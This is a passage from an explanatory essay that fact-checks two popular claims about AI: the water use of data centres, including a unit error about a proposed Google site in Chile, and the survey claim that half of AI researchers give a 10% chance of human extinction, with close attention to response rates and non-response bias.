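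Researchers and companies disagree about whether off-site water belongs in the total. According to VU Amsterdam's *AI's hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025), Google said it left this water out because it does not fully control how much water power plants use. De Vries-Gao replies that companies already report the carbon emissions from the electricity they buy, which they don't control either. Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote a major American report on data-centre energy, told WIRED he increasingly thinks off-site water should be left out, because people rarely count it for other industries. Either choice is reasonable if the figure is labelled, but it isn't reasonable to compare an on-site figure with a total, and both Google and its critics' readers have had trouble avoiding this.

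### A data centre and a city of 88,000

The largest error in this debate came from a mistaken unit. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed for Cerrillos, near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's 88,000 residents.

Google's filing gave a figure of 169 litres of drinking water a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year. The municipal water agency had said in response to a freedom-of-information request that households in Cerrillos used 5,097,946 litres in 2019. Google's annual figure is 1,045 times the agency's. But 5.1 million litres a year among 88,000 people is 0.16 litres per person per day, less than a glass of water for drinking, cooking and washing combined.

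Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, noticed this and correctly guessed that someone had confused litres with cubic metres, which are 1,000 times larger. The mistake was in the agency's document. With the correct unit, each resident used about 159 litres a day, and the ratio falls to 1.045.

Hao had been suspicious of the number before publication. In a comment under Masley's post, she explained that her Chilean collaborator had asked the agency whether it had mixed up these units, and got no reply. Dividing the figure by the population would have settled the question. They instead consulted journalists and organizations that had followed the story, and these sources corroborated the figure. The sources may have been relying on the same document, in which case their agreement was no more independent than that of the newspapers that repeated the 3 Wh claim.

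Hao (2025) published a correction in December and took full responsibility. According to the corrected sentence in the book, the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

Masley thinks even this is misleading, because 169 litres a second was the most Google would have been allowed to draw. He points to Google's data centres at The Dalles in Oregon, which had a permit for about the same amount and used around 20% of it. On that basis he expected the Chilean site to use about a million gallons a day, which he put at 0.22 times the city's use. He also made an arithmetic error. A million gallons a day is 1.38 billion litres a year, not the 1.767 billion in his post. The corrected figure is 27% of what households in Cerrillos used.

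Hao kept the maximum because there is no agreed discount for a data centre that does not exist yet, and because companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, sought a 48% increase for three existing sites in Aragon, Spain. Her wording, "could use", is accurate for a permit, but the figure is a poor forecast of a normal year because the site would reach it only by drawing its maximum every second for twelve months.

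She also corrected a confusion between withdrawal and consumption. Li and colleagues had projected that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, including water for power plants, and consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion. Hao had converted the larger range to gallons but written that AI could "consume" that much. She changed the word to "use". Masley, who also caught this error, made his own mistake when he calculated how little of the water would be drinkable. He took 150 to 280 billion litres as the on-site consumption of AI worldwide, but in the paper that range is for all data centres in the United States in 2028.

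Even people who write about AI's water use professionally can confuse units. The Council for the Advancement of Science Writing's *Uncovering the tangled story behind AI's water use* says the largest American data centres will consume 60 to 124 billion litres of water in 2028, "double or even quadruple" a 2023 level of about 35 billion gallons. But 35 billion gallons is 132 billion litres, more than the top of the projected range, so the 2023 figure was probably meant to be in litres.

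### Dry places and hot days

Total water use can be large even if each prompt uses little. At Google's rate, a billion median prompts would take 260,000 litres of cooling water. WIRED reports that the Google data centre that uses the most water, in Iowa, consumed about 2.7 million gallons (10 million litres) a day in 2024. Data centres also train models, handle much heavier requests and run services unrelated to chatbots.

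The national total is still modest. Cooling American data centres took 66 billion litres of water in 2023, less than 1% of the country's consumption, according to Knowable Magazine. *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (Harvard's Salata Institute, 2026) puts the total for 472 large American sites at about 300 billion litres a year, but three-quarters of that is for electricity. De Vries-Gao estimates that AI alone used 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres worldwide in 2025, including off-site water, which VU Amsterdam compares to all the bottled water people drink in a year.

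Annual totals can hide the main difficulty for a local water system, which is meeting demand on the hottest day. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study Ren also worked on, found that a data centre's peak daily use is often six times its average and sometimes more than ten times. A ratio of six would mean that average use is 17% of the peak, close to the 20% Masley found at The Dalles. Masley's estimate is therefore probably closer to what the Chilean site would have used in a year, and Hao's to what the pipes would have had to deliver on the peak day.

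Han and colleagues project that if American data centres use as much water per kWh in 2030 as they did in 2024, they will account for about 1% of the water that public systems withdraw and 4 to 7% of the water that those systems' users consume. They would also need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity. New York City uses roughly 1,000 million gallons a day. If the industry cuts its water use per kWh by 10% every year, data centres would need only 227 to 604 million gallons a day of new capacity.

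That demand would fall on a limited number of places, some of which cannot meet it. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, which may have been all of the spare supply. A representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". Operators can switch to dry cooling, which uses no water on site but needs more electricity, especially on summer afternoons when the grid is already strained.

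Even by the corrected figure, Google was requesting as much drinking water for one building in Cerrillos as all the households in the area combined used, and Chile was already nine years into a severe drought. Google dropped the project after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer.

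## Do half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction?

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace has led four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, at the research project AI Impacts. For the 2022 round, her team contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) responded. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome.

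### What AI Impacts asked

Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good", for example with fast-growing human flourishing, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%. A quarter of respondents gave it no chance, while 9% gave it a chance of at least 50%, which helped pull the average up to 14%.

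This wording dated from 2016 and didn't specify how bad "extremely bad" was. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) explained that she had therefore added two questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the question about AI advances in general and 10% for the one about humans' inability to control advanced AI. A disaster caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than a disaster caused by AI in any way, but different people answered the two questions, and Grace thought the mismatch might be due to chance.

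### How respondents became all researchers

In March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two technology critics, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, opened an essay in the *New York Times* with the survey. They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had given it a 10% chance of crashing. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), they wrote of "half of those surveyed" and kept the clause about disempowerment, so they were more careful than some later writers.

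However, they wrongly described the respondents as over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", when a paper at one of two conferences was enough to qualify. The comparison with the plane's engineers depends on that description. The clause about disempowerment also appears only in the two added questions, and of those, only the one about control had a median of 10%. If they meant that result, "half" was about 81 of the 162 people who answered the question.

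A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark broadened the claim in *Time*. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) wrote that "half of AI researchers" gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and later in the article he wrote "half of all AI researchers". He had turned respondents into the whole field and an extremely bad outcome into extinction, and had dropped the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Futurism repeated his first version. The result is a mutant statistic, though it is much closer to its sound original than the gun sentence is.

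*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that collects warnings from AI scientists, shows that campaigners can report the figure accurately. It gives the 48% as a share of respondents and quotes the words "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Its only errors are that it calls the respondents conference attendees, when they were conference authors, and implies that all 738 answered the question.

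People can also misread the survey as more reassuring than it is. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns that a median of 5% does not mean that about 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome. In press coverage of the next round, IFLScience called the 5% a mean, although the mean answer to that question was 16.2%, and Gizmodo wrote in a caption that "some researchers" gave at least a 10% chance to extinction through loss of control, although 51% of those asked did.

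### The 2023 survey

That round, in October 2023, was much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate, from researchers who had published at six venues instead of two. The survey repeated the original question and the two added ones, and included a new one with a time limit.

| Outcome | Answers in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
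|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 149 | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 162 | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI within 100 years | not asked | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The share had therefore fallen to 38% on the question behind the famous 48%. Surveying more venues probably doesn't explain the fall, because respondents from the original two conferences answered much like the others. "About half of respondents" still fairly describes the answers on extinction or disempowerment.

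The table also shows how crude the median is here. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more. The second and third questions differ by only four percentage points in the last column, but one median is twice the other. The share for the first question fell by ten points between 2022 and 2023, but its median stayed the same.

### What a 17% response rate can establish

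Four out of five people whom AI Impacts contacted in 2022 never responded, and their opinions count too if the claim is about "all AI researchers". The true share among everyone contacted is:

response rate × share among respondents + (1 − response rate) × share among the rest

The first part is 0.17 × 48%, or about 8%. Nobody knows the share among the rest, so the true share could be anywhere from 8%, if none of them would have given 10% or more, to 91%, if all of them would have. Because only 559 of the 738 respondents answered this question, the range is actually wider, from 6% to 93%.

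The 2023 survey was bigger, but the range is hardly narrower, at about 6% to 91%, because its width depends on the response rate and not on the number of answers. Most surveys would also have a wide range. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, which would give a range 74 points wide.

Nobody seriously proposes either extreme, but a smaller difference between respondents and non-respondents could still change the headline figure. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to give 10% or more, the true 2022 share would be 27%. Judging the headline figure therefore requires evidence about non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey have different views from those who don't.

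### Did worried researchers answer more often?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell fact-checked the claim on her blog in 2023 and was not convinced. Critics that year pointed to the low response rate and the small number of people who answered the explicit extinction questions. Grace replied to these and other objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025.

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts assigned many of the questions at random, so most participants never saw the extinction question, which 149 people answered. Random assignment doesn't bias the result, so the complaint about few answers is mostly a misunderstanding. The smaller sample does make the result noisier, with a margin of error of about eight points either way for a share near half.

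Grace also denies that many people dropped out, but her figures are for 2023, when 95% of respondents finished. In 2022, the round that produced the claim, only 73% did. That is probably why 179 of the 738 respondents did not answer a question meant for everyone. If all 179 had answered with less than 10%, the share who said 10% or more would have been 36% instead of 48%.

Other people never started the survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and in 2023 everyone invited was offered $50 or an equivalent reward. Some people could still have guessed that the survey covered risk from the names and links in the email, or found out by opening it. Of the 3,270 who opened it in 2023, 492 left without answering anything. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific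 American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined because he disliked their slant.

Refusals like his would bias the result. Grace knows of a few, and based on a tiny informal poll, such people might make up 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks that figure is too high. If it is right, all of them would have answered below 10%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the 2023 share would fall from 38% to about 35%. Grace is therefore right that this alone makes little difference.

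Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to take part. Margaret Mitchell, an ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face (not the Mitchell who did the fact-check), told Scientific American that busy senior people would be missing, and these figures support her guess.

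But the groups that were less likely to respond don't seem to hold very different views. Among highly cited respondents, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents and 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field. Researchers in Asia were also less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median for extinction or disempowerment, 10% instead of 5%, so their lower response rate would make the survey understate the field's concern. These comparisons use only traits that can be looked up, and they don't show what the non-respondents think about extinction.

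Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents, and they are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI risk. Only 10.3% of respondents had given the matter "a great deal" of thought, so people deeply worried about AI risk can't have made up much of the sample.

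This is good evidence that a typical AI researcher gives a figure of around 5%, but weaker evidence for Tegmark's claim. Two groups can have the same median of 5% and still differ by ten percentage points in how many say 10% or more, as the 2022 and 2023 respondents did.

A survey of a self-selected crowd suggests how heavy selection can affect answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the extinction question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5%, about three times the average among the 2023 ESPAI respondents. The audience differed from those researchers in other ways and answered more than two years later, so the gap doesn't reflect selection alone. Still, the ESPAI respondents answered very differently from people who came because the topic interested them. Selection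 could also lower the average. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys of AI researchers may attract too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

### Leading questions and guesses

Dietterich objected that many of the questions are written from the viewpoint of people who already believe in existential risk, and that some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

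The criticism that the survey leads people is weak for the question behind the 48%, which lists an extremely good outcome first. In 2022, the median for that outcome was 10%, twice the median for the worst one. The criticism is stronger for the three explicit questions, which name a single catastrophe and ask for a number. That may partly explain why they drew higher shares in 2023. It is fine to ask a question that depends on an assumption about machine intelligence, but anyone quoting the answer has to include that assumption.

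Critics have a stronger case when they call the answers guesses. In 2023, the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two events are nearly the same. In a 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences as in 2022, the median answer to a similar question about long-run outcomes was 2% for "extremely bad", not 5%.

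Grace and colleagues also describe a much larger effect, which Ezra Karger and others found among college graduates. The graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, this has been observed only once, and that someone who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers, with a median of 9%. This is a reasonable defence of the answers as sincere opinions, but it doesn't make them accurate, and she agrees that they are rough estimates and not reliable forecasts. She thinks they are mainly useful for refuting the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

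The objection to the word "extinction" also still holds, because none of the four questions asks about extinction alone. In 2023 Grace guessed that many of the "extremely bad" answers referred to disasters on the scale of extinction. By 2025 she was more cautious, and wrote that some evidence suggested literal extinction was only a small part of what respondents had in mind. Some had described other risks in their comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those than about extinction.

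Some critics also distrust the survey because its funders include Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has backed campaigns about AI risk. Grace answers that this work is easy to fund and that much of the money goes to paying respondents, to reduce bias. The funding is a good reason to inspect the methods, but the critics have not shown that it changed a result.

### Later surveys and single opinions

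AI Impacts has since released the results of the 2024 round. Its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" and gives no extinction figure. It also wrongly calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers "at the time", although the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had about 4,250 respondents, 53% more than the 2023 ESPAI, but they were only 4% of the people contacted. If half the respondents held an opinion, anywhere from 2% to 98% of the people contacted could hold it. Grace adds that the team did not choose its sample transparently, reported no attempt to measure non-response bias, and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. She runs the competing survey, so it is worth checking her criticisms against the paper.

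In September 2026, many newspapers and websites were instead reporting individuals' estimates of the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The article also gave figures of 10 to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the year before.

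These are individual judgements from people journalists quote because they are prominent. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while three of the four ESPAI questions have no time limit and the fourth covers a century. His 10% doesn't confirm the survey's 10%, because one person's estimate can't show how many others share it.
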